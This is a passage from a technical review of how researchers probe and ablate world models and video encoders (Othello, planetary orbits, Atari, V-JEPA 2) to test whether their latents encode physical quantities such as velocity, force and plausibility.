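In the corridor, the procedure would start by giving each square a random label, 0 or 1. A copy of the model trains on 100 histories, each labelled according to its final square, and then labels new histories. The team repeats this with 100 sets of random labels. If the model generalises by square, R and RRL should get the same label every time, while R and RR should get different labels about half the time. Accuracy would be the wrong measure, because the examples may leave some squares unlabelled. The two scores,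 for respecting and distinguishing states, are

$$\text{R-IB} = P(\hat y = \hat y' \mid \text{same state}), \qquad \text{D-IB} = P(\hat y \neq \hat y' \mid \text{different states}),$$

where $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the labels predicted for two histories. The team rescales both so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to ideal behaviour.

In a corridor of five squares, a transformer whose top-ranked moves were always legal scored 0.48 for treating histories that lead to the same state alike, and 0.68 for distinguishing histories that lead to different states. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures. In Othello, a transformer pretrained on game records scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than an untrained transformer, which scored 0.71 and 0.84.

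One reason is that the Othello model tends to merge boards with the same legal next moves. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar vectors. They see this as an advantage because a model that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal move.

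The Othello scores are weak evidence that the model lacks a representation of the board. A network that encoded all 64 squares perfectly might still give similar boards the same label, because nothing in 100 examples shows that the labels are arbitrary. The scores also depend on the number of examples. With 10 examples the transformer scored 0.86 and 0.36, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. On a more natural new task, predicting which colour has more pieces, the pretrained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. The model had therefore learned something useful about the board from pretraining, which fits other researchers' success in decoding board positions from Othello models.

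### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating each bin as a separate symbol. On new systems, its predicted positions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

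$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The model was trained on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system and predicted the remaining forces poorly. The team also fine-tuned it on about 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to describe its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none resembled Newton's law. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible for a method that had the state. A formula search can also return nonsense when the predictions are merely inaccurate, so the five formulas do not show that the network contains five laws.

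Predicting an orbit does not require everything in the force law. When the star is much heavier than the planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so an optimal predictor can discard that mass. The results were still poor after the team partly allowed for this by scaling the force vectors within each system, supplying the formula search with two true force values for every test system, and repeating the work with two bodies of similar mass.

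A model that fails this kind of test may also still have learned the law. The team gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coordinates of an orbit and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Newton's law was surely in the training data of all three, but they didn't apply it, and most of their predictions for the other points were poor.

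Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit model received its data. The coordinates were divided into bins, and neighbouring bins start training with unrelated vectors. In the released model, a linear readout of these vectors recovered the coordinates only roughly ($R^2 \approx 0.86$, where 1 is perfect). A model that represents positions this imprecisely will struggle to compute distances, and therefore forces. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates and, as in GameNGen's training, added noise to the past inputs. They then used linear probes to look for the force and the parameters of the orbit's ellipse.

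| Past positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Ellipse parameters ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history, the model seems to fit an ellipse and continue it. It cannot easily do that from only two positions, and the force then becomes decodable. This supports the view that the original failure was not inevitable. However, Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe, so their work does not reverse that probe's result. They also used simpler data, with the same central mass in every system.

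It is also unsurprising to find the force in the two-position model. Over a short time step, acceleration is roughly $(p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1})/\Delta t^2$, a linear combination of the two inputs and the correct output. A linear probe could therefore recover it from any network that keeps its inputs and predicts accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would generalise better to unfamiliar orbits, but on familiar kinds of orbit, the models with longer histories made smaller errors.

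## Reading physical quantities out of latents with probes

A probe's score, like the one for force in Liu and colleagues' orbit models, means little until we know how the researchers trained the probe and what they compared the score with.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers freeze the world model, run it on recordings from a simulator, and save each latent $z_i$ with the true value $y_i$ of the quantity they are looking for. They fit a simple function from latents to true values on some of the recordings and test it on the others. A linear probe learns only a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, usually by minimising

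$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w^\top z_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Many studies also train a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can read quantities that the latents encode nonlinearly.

Suppose a latent has two entries, $p+v$ and $p-v$, for a ball at position $p$ with velocity $v$. A probe with weights of ½ and −½ recovers the velocity, even though neither entry equals it. For a ball at 40 moving at 3 pixels per frame, the entries are 43 and 37, and half their difference is 3.

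The usual score compares the probe's readings $\hat y_i$ with always guessing the average $\bar y$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

If four test balls move at 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels per frame and the probe predicts 1.2, 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1, the squared errors add up to 0.10. The squared differences between the true speeds and their average add up to 5, so $R^2$ is 1 - 0.10/5 = 0.98. The mean absolute error is 0.15 pixels per frame. A probe that always predicted the average, 2.5, would have an $R^2$ of 0, and one with a larger total squared error than that would have a negative $R^2$.

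$R^2$ depends on how widely the test values are spread, so the error in physical units is worth reporting too. If three fast balls move at 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2 and the probe reads each speed 0.5 too low, $R^2$ is −8.4, although the readings are only about 8% off. Probes that extrapolate often produce strongly negative scores like this one, and *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports all such scores as −1.

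Angles need separate treatment because 359° and 1° are only 2° apart but differ by 358 as numbers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train one probe for the sine and another for the cosine, convert the two outputs into an angle, and measure the error along the shorter arc between the predicted and true angles.

The split between training and test data matters more than any of this. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the probe can succeed by memorising the recording. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Frozen in a Frame*, 2026) once obtained a velocity $R^2$ of about 0.86 that came entirely from this leak. They removed the leak by keeping all frames from an episode in the same set.

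### Controls and the mistakes they catch

Researchers can check the procedure for faults by shuffling the labels, so that the true values are assigned to the wrong recordings. A probe refitted to these labels should score about zero. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) reports an average $R^2$ of −0.056 from this test on video generators. Shuffling whole recordings, as they did, is best. If every frame gets its own random label, memorising the recording no longer improves the score, so the control cannot expose a leak between neighbouring frames.

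A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading out an answer the model has computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk with probes trained to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

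| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise far more. A similar control for the ball would divide the screen into small cells and give each cell a random speed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are poor counterparts to natural tasks because their best solution is pure memorisation.

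MLP probes are useful alongside linear ones, even when their selectivity is low. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports that a linear probe's predictions of the block's angle in Push-T from LeWM's latents had a correlation of 0.902 with the true angle, while an MLP's had a correlation of 0.989. The linear result alone would have understated what the latents contain. Comparing the two probes shows how directly a quantity is encoded, provided that the MLP also passes its controls.

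Probing the raw input shows which quantities can be read without a model, such as the position of a single white ball on a black background. Probing an untrained copy of the network shows which ones any large network would make readable. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables through 256 fixed random waves and then through an untrained network. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. Probes also do almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones in Rayworld, a simulated environment for testing edits to latents.

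Kutluozen and colleagues propose also running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the variation in the latents a linear function of the true variables can explain. The share was about 20% for untrained networks, 78% for trained ones and 99% for those trained with a penalty on large weights. The measure separates these three cases well in a world with two variables, but it is less useful for testing whether a world model encodes velocity, because a good latent also has to describe everything else in the scene, and velocity may account for only a small part of its variation.

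### Why one frame cannot show velocity

Without motion blur, a single frame $g(p_t)$ shows a ball's position $p_t$ but not its velocity, so an encoder $h$ that receives one frame at a time computes a latent $z_t = h(g(p_t))$ that depends only on position. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that no single-frame encoder, however large, can encode velocity unless position already determines it.

They confirmed the result on the released LeWM models for four benchmarks. Linear probes read positions with an $R^2$ of about 0.94 to 0.98, but no velocity probe on a single latent scored above zero. As a further control, they predicted velocity from the true positions and got an $R^2$ of up to 0.08, because objects in some places tend to move in particular ways. A slightly positive velocity score may therefore reflect only position.

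Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider varied the number of frames in a task where a cart has to balance a pole. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled values. With one frame, the velocity error was about 130% for both TD-MPC2 and LeWM. With three frames, it fell to 11% for TD-MPC2 and 10% for LeWM. LeWM encodes each frame separately, so its probe received three consecutive latents and could compare them.

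Probing a sequence of latents does not always help: in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' tests, linear probes on three consecutive LeWM latents also failed to recover velocity. The benchmarks may be part of the reason. Push-T damps motion as strongly as its physics engine allows, and in Reacher, random forces change the arm's velocity between recorded frames. Researchers need to check that velocity can be inferred from the frames before concluding that a model does not encode it.

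### Testing the probe on unfamiliar states

A probe fitted to balls at speeds of 1 to 4 may rely on a pattern in the latents that holds only at those speeds. Testing it on balls at speed 6 would show whether the pattern continues. If the probe predicts 4, that could mean either that the encoder has clipped the speed or that it represents fast balls in a way the probe was not fitted to read.

*Grid or Nodes?* (2026) ran into this problem with FloWM, a world model with a built-in set of velocities. A probe trained on standard videos located fewer of the moving blocks in videos with more varied velocities. Even among blocks that moved at a built-in velocity, it found only 75.8%. The drop could mean either that the model's memory had deteriorated or that it had entered states that were new to the probe. Training new probes on the varied videos did not settle which, because they fitted their training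 videos at 93% but found only 6.2% of blocks in new ones.

In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, probes on networks trained with the weight penalty kept working outside the probes' own training data at every network size, while probes on untrained networks did so only when the networks were large. Success on unfamiliar cases is therefore better evidence than a high score on familiar ones, but it doesn't rule out a large untrained network.

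Kneifl and colleagues trained probes on some scenes and tested them on others in three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated 200 videos each of rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects, added noise to the compressed videos, and recorded the activations as each generator removed the noise. The probes still worked to some extent when the background, the viewpoint, or the shape or number of objects changed, so they do not depend entirely on one scene's appearance. These changes do not test whether the activations encode speeds outside the range the probes were trained on.

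The same study shows why it helps to probe the input as well. Probes for gravity and launch angle had an $R^2$ 0.40 to 0.69 higher on the activations than on the compressed video and opening frame that the model received, even at the lowest noise level. At the highest level, where the noise had 10,000 times the power of the signal, probes could read a rolling ball's speed from the activations of Wan and CogVideoX but not from the input. The clean opening frame does not show speed, so the models probably extracted it from the noisy video.

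In these experiments, probes could partly read a ball's speed after a collision from activations for the frames before it. This does not show that the generator predicted the speed, because its input is a noisy version of the whole clip, including the later frames. A model that had to predict those frames could not have obtained the speed from them.

### Ball and paddle in two Atari models

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, March 2026) probed two world models, IRIS and the diffusion model DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS has a visual tokeniser that turns each frame into 16 discrete codes and a transformer that predicts future codes. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames of each game and took the true positions and scores from the game's memory. The table gives $R^2$ in Breakout for the best layer.

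| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, MLP | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, where the picture is simpler, both models reached at least 0.95 for the ball. The near-perfect results for the paddle and score in Breakout are not evidence of learning, because a linear probe predicts them equally well from the pixels.

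The pixel probe scored −1.31 on the ball, much worse than guessing the average. This suggests that the probe overfitted, so the ball may not be the stronger evidence it appears to be. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, more than the roughly 8,000 frames available to train each probe. A probe on an untrained model also scored about −1.2, although such probes often do well elsewhere. Both baselines might have done much better with a stronger weight penalty or fewer inputs. Zhang used five-fold cross-validation but does not say whether all frames from an episode were kept in the same fold.

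In IRIS, most of the information comes from the tokeniser. A probe on the tokeniser's encoder predicts the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.83, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the tokeniser handles space while the transformer handles time. That is plausible, but the probes covered only positions and scores. Probing the transformer for the ball's velocity would have tested this better.

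DIAMOND compresses the image to a narrow middle stage, where a linear probe works best, and then expands it again. In a later stage, the linear probe's $R^2$ for the ball's horizontal position was −0.27, while an MLP probe's was 0.91, so the position was still encoded but no longer linearly decodable. Zhang calls the difference between the two probes' scores a "selectivity gap", but it involves no control task, which selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense requires.

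Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads, or that the latents are good for planning. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four models of Push-T had almost the same $R^2$ for the state, 0.89 or 0.90, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

Zhang therefore also changed the latents, replacing the activations $h$ in a middle layer of IRIS with $h + \alpha\hat w$, where $\hat w$ is a linear probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Zhang measured the resulting change in the predicted probabilities of the next codes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97 between the size of the shift and the KL divergence. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

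The correlation does not support that conclusion. For a small shift along *any* direction $u$ of length 1,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, u^\top F u,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to the activations. The divergence grows with $\alpha^2$ whether or not $u$ has anything to do with the ball. If the shifts are spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is 0.968. A random direction with any effect on the output would therefore score about 0.97 as well. To show specific use, the probe's direction would have to change the output more than random directions of the same length, or move the predicted ball to the expected place.

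A shift along the paddle's direction had about 16 times as much effect as one along the ball's, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But shifts of the same length may correspond to different distances on the screen for the two objects, so their effects are not directly comparable.

Zhang also replaced each of the 16 codes in turn with zeros, an average or a random code. The codes' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements, with rank correlations of at least 0.93 in Breakout. The most important code covered the area with the score and bricks, not the ball, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted codes. The effect of replacing a code was moderately correlated with its distance from the ball in Breakout (0.56) but only weakly in Pong (0.13). These results show which parts of the picture affect the prediction, but not whether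 the ball's position is responsible, because a patch also contains other information.

### Telling possible from impossible events

Probes can also be trained to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, rather than to read out a quantity. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues did this in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026). They compared V-JEPA models, which predict latents, with VideoMAE models, which fill in missing pixels, and the diffusion generator LTX-Video.

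On IntPhys 2, a set of four videos counts as solved only if both possible videos score higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six. The second test uses 4,943 pairs of similar videos from the Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) benchmark, and a pair counts as solved only if both answers are right. The team trained linear and MLP probes on averaged latents, as well as an attentive probe, a small transformer that reads the latents of all patches and frames. The table gives the percentage solved, using each model's best layer.

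| Model | IntPhys 2: linear | MLP | Attentive | MVP: linear | MLP | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

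No training method does best in every comparison. The IntPhys 2 test has only 51 sets, so each one changes a model's score by about two percentage points, and small differences mean little. Most differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAE models of the same size were not statistically significant. The models' training data also differed, so even a clear gap would not show the effect of the training method alone.

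The choice of probe matters more. With linear probes, LTX-Video has the best result on MVP and nearly the best on IntPhys 2, but with attentive probes it comes last on both. An attentive probe could in principle solve the task by itself, but one trained on random labels solved at most 20% of the sets and 17% of the pairs, so it could not succeed by fitting arbitrary labels.

To check whether the probes respond to events or to still images, the team also tested them on videos with shuffled frames and on videos of a single repeated frame. On MVP, both changes lowered every score substantially. On IntPhys 2, shuffling the frames did not change the scores of V-JEPA 2.1 with a linear or attentive probe. Those probes evidently do not rely on the order of events, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they read out a physical process.

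*The Invisible Hand of Physics*, also from June 2026, favours diffusion models more strongly. Its team compressed real test videos and ran each generator's noise-removal process backwards in 100 small steps, recording activations along the way. Linear probes then classified each video as possible or impossible from these activations. A Wan model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 81.3% across two older benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. LTX-Video and CogVideoX also beat every V-JEPA and VideoMAE model in the comparison.

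The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because *The Invisible Hand of Physics* used only linear probes, and LTX-Video also did well with linear probes in Punzo and colleagues' tests. That paper also averaged accuracy over all layers, which lowers the scores of models whose early layers contain little of the information. On IntPhys 2, all the models it tested scored between roughly 55% and 68%, and the diffusion models had no clear lead.

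Probes on the autoencoder's latents stayed at 50%, so the generator makes the difference between possible and impossible videos linearly readable. An untrained generator would be a stricter control, because its random weights also mix information across frames, and that alone may make a sudden disappearance easier to detect.

According to the study's subtitle, these models "know more than they show". The team did not score the models' own videos for physical correctness, so the comparison between what they know and what they show relies on other studies of generated video. The claim is plausible, given how badly generators do on Physics-IQ and FlipTest. However, recognising a violation in a finished video is easier than generating a correct continuation, so a model could recognise violations without having what it needs to generate correct video.

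The team also probed for physical quantities, using Kang and colleagues' clips of balls in parabolic flight. The probes recovered the initial position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 in all three generators, and the initial velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.88 in Wan and about 0.99 in the other two. These generators were trained on natural video, unlike the models that failed to extrapolate in Kang and colleagues' experiments. We therefore cannot tell from this result whether those models encoded a fast ball's speed and then failed to use it.

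Accuracy depended on how the team obtained the activations. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, Wan's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although the recovered noise still reproduced the video well. The team concludes that the physical information lies along the exact path from noise to video. Kneifl and colleagues instead added noise to their videos and still decoded speed and gravity, so some physical quantities can be decoded without the exact path.

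Plausibility was easiest to read at layer 22 of Wan's 30 layers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) similarly describes a "Physics Emergence Zone" in the middle layers of V-JEPA 2. Finally, the team added noise to one layer at a time while Wan generated a video, then scored the result with the plausibility probes. Noise lowered the score most in layers 3 to 5, so the layers where a probe reads a property best are not necessarily the ones that most affect the output.

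## Removing parts of a model to see what it uses

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe can read by ablation, which means removing something from the model and checking which predictions get worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found a case where probing and ablation gave different results for the language model BERT. A linear probe on the latents that BERT uses to predict words could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But when the team removed this information, BERT still predicted 94% of words correctly. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this test would miss because an ablation only detects use after the point of removal.

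Researchers can remove a component, such as an attention head, or a piece of information, such as velocity.

### Switching off components

A transformer turns each patch of a video into a vector, called a token, and updates the tokens layer by layer. Within a layer, several attention heads pass information between tokens. Switching off a token, head or layer requires putting some value in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual choices. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a reference set, and resample ablation inserts its output for a different input.

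The choice of ablation method can change the result a great deal, even when each method removes the same information. Suppose one component supplies a ball's speed to the rest of a model, and speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common. Zero ablation replaces the speed with 0, so the mean squared error is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/4 = 7.5. Mean ablation replaces it with 2.5, and the error is 1.25, a sixth as large. Resample ablation replaces it with the speed of another ball chosen at random, and the error is 2.5.

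Zero ablation misleads when zero is an unusual or meaningful value to the rest of the network. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tests this on DINOv3, an image encoder with four "register" tokens that do not correspond to any patch. Setting the registers to zero cut the accuracy of a classifier trained on DINOv3's features from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with averages, matched noise or the registers of other images left accuracy at about 62%. Accuracy therefore depends on the registers holding plausible values, but not on those values coming from the image being classified. These replacements can still reveal real dependence. Replacing the token that summarises the whole image with an average reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

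An average can also be an unnatural value. If a component encodes direction of motion as a point on a circle, the average over all directions is the centre of the circle, which no moving ball would produce. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in some image classifiers. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the reference set. If every reference clip shows a ball at speed 3, the replacement still encodes that speed.

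Resample ablation uses realistic replacement values, but these can supply false information, such as a fast ball's speed in a clip of a slow one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the original information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that damages the model's performance least. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 small, using a task in which it completes sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 33% of that of mean ablation and 18% of that of resample ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other three methods therefore came from the replacement value.

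### Removing one variable from the latents

Speed may be spread over many components, so researchers also try to remove a variable while leaving the rest of the latent alone. A two-dimensional example shows why this is difficult. Let the latent contain a ball's next position and its current one, $z = (p+v,\; p)$, where $p$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and measured as differences from their averages. A probe with weights $w = (1, -1)$ reads the velocity exactly. The simplest removal is an orthogonal projection, which subtracts the part of $z$ that lies along $w$:

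$$z' = z - \frac{w^\top z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

For $p = 10$ and $v = 2$, the latent is (12, 10) and the probe outputs 2. Since $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 2$, the projection subtracts (1, −1) and leaves (11, 11). The old probe now outputs 0, but some velocity information remains because both entries equal $p + v/2$. If position and velocity have equal variance, a new probe can predict velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.2.

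Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Elazar and colleagues used, therefore trains a new probe after each removal, removes that probe's direction, and repeats until probes fail. In this example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), which erases the position along with the velocity.

*LEACE* (2023) presents a more precise method, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. It subtracts along a different vector $c$, which lists the covariance of each latent entry with the variable. For a single variable, its formula reduces to

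$$z' = z - \frac{w^\top z}{w^\top c}\,c ,$$

where $w$ is the least-squares probe. Only the first entry in the example covaries with velocity, so $c$ points along (1, 0), and the method turns (12, 10) into (10, 10). This removes the velocity and leaves the position intact. The LEACE paper proves that the method leaves nothing for a linear probe to use, while changing the latents as little as possible on average. Nonlinear probes may still recover the variable, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

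### Checks that an ablation needs

Almost any change to a network harms it, so a researcher should compare the damage from removing chosen directions with the damage from removing the same number of random ones. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the BERT study with this control. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each word's grammatical role is removed. Its normal accuracy is 94.1%. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average latent of the other classes to the average latent of that class.

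| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without grammatical roles | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The loss of 85 percentage points after INLP is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles, because removing random directions did even more harm. BERT's latents have only 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions cover practically all of them. The loss after LEACE is good evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles, but it is only about 7 percentage points.

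Researchers also need to train a new probe after the removal to confirm that the information is gone. In the same study, removal with either LEACE or mean projection reduced probe accuracy from about 75% to 14%, close to the 11% from always guessing the most common role.

Researchers can test whether the damage is specific by checking that the model can still do an unrelated task, or by restoring the removed information to see whether accuracy recovers. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct grammatical roles to the latents and retrained the output stage, accuracy reached about 97% after LEACE or mean projection but only 87% after INLP, so INLP had evidently destroyed other information too.

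An ablation can also fail to show that a model uses a part. If two attention heads both carry a ball's speed, removing either one may change nothing, and only removing both shows that the model needs the speed. Other components may also compensate for the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer in a language model caused another to contribute more. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such compensation is already present in the intact model. They studied neurons that carry a true-or-false judgement and found others that counteract this judgement in proportion to its strength. If one neuron adds 10 to an answer's score and another subtracts 4 in response, removing the first lowers the score by only 6.

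Finally, the altered latents should stay within the range the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that even swapping values between natural latents can move a latent outside this range. If natural latents fill a disc of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first entry of one with the second entry of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it is a serious problem if the unnatural latent activates pathways that the model otherwise never uses, because the output may then match the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

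A partial check is to compare the change an edit makes to the latents with their natural variation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the edited latents were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, while the lengths of natural latents at the same positions mostly differed by factors of 0.90 to 1.11.

### The Physics Emergence Zone

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, February 2026) uses probes, ablation and edits to study two kinds of video encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The team averaged the latents of all patches at every layer and trained a linear probe to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and rose to about 85 to 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. The team calls this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked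 in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

Probes that detected shuffled frames improved at a similar depth to the zone, but probes for counting objects, classifying images and recognising actions did not show the same pattern, so the zone does not mark a general improvement in the latents. This suggests that the zone is related to following events over time.

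The team then probed motion, using 392 simulated clips of one ball moving in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. They could read speed from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only in the zone. In the layers before the zone, information about direction was fragmented and tied to particular places in the frame. Within the zone, single patches became enough to read direction, and probes trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

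Each V-JEPA 2 token covers two consecutive frames, so it can encode how much the picture changes before any attention takes place. This would explain why speed is readable so early.

To find out what produces the transition, Joseph and colleagues examined the attention heads. In the zone, some heads are unusually local, drawing on nearby patches and moments, while others are long-range. V-JEPA 2 divides a clip into 14 by 14 patches and eight time steps. The team blocked attention between nearby tokens in the zone's layers and scaled up the remaining attention to compensate. The table shows probe performance at different blocking distances.

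| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 13 patches and 6 time steps | Below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

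Performance on image classification, the unrelated task, largely holds up under all but the widest blocking. This is reasonable evidence that attention in the zone helps build the information about direction and plausibility. It is weaker evidence that *local* attention matters most, because the team reports no control that blocks an equal amount of attention at random, and blocking everything within three time steps removes 69% of the links between tokens, which is too many to count as a local change. Image classification is also a lenient control, since classifying a still image does not require combining information from different moments.

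The ablation also measures only what probes can read, and a probe may fail on unfamiliar latents that still contain the information, as in the FloWM study. A drop in the probe's score does not show that V-JEPA 2 uses direction when it predicts the rest of a video.

### The case against a compact physical state

A physics engine, such as the one in a video game, stores a few variables such as position and velocity and uses them for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the video models represent physical information separately for each task, rather than in a compact state that can be reused. They base this conclusion mainly on the geometry of the latents and the number of dimensions that encode direction.

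In the smallest V-JEPA 2, which has 24 layers, the probes for direction and plausibility use nearly orthogonal subspaces. The average angles between these subspaces are 69° to 75° from the zone up to layer 19. The direction subspace contains 7 to 13% of the plausibility subspace, as expected for random subspaces of the same sizes.

This shows that the two probes rely on different features, but a physics engine could produce the same result. A program that tracks a ball's position and velocity might set a separate flag when the ball vanishes. The flag depends on the state, but a probe for the flag would not use the velocity, because a ball can vanish while moving in any direction. Plausibility is not a linear function of direction, so there is little reason to expect the two subspaces to overlap, even if the model computes both from a shared state.

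The ablation supports their conclusion somewhat better. Blocking attention within three patches lowered plausibility accuracy to 67.2%. Blocking one time step as well almost eliminated readable direction, but lowered plausibility accuracy only a little further, to 61.7%. The information still supporting the plausibility judgement apparently did not depend much on a linearly readable direction.

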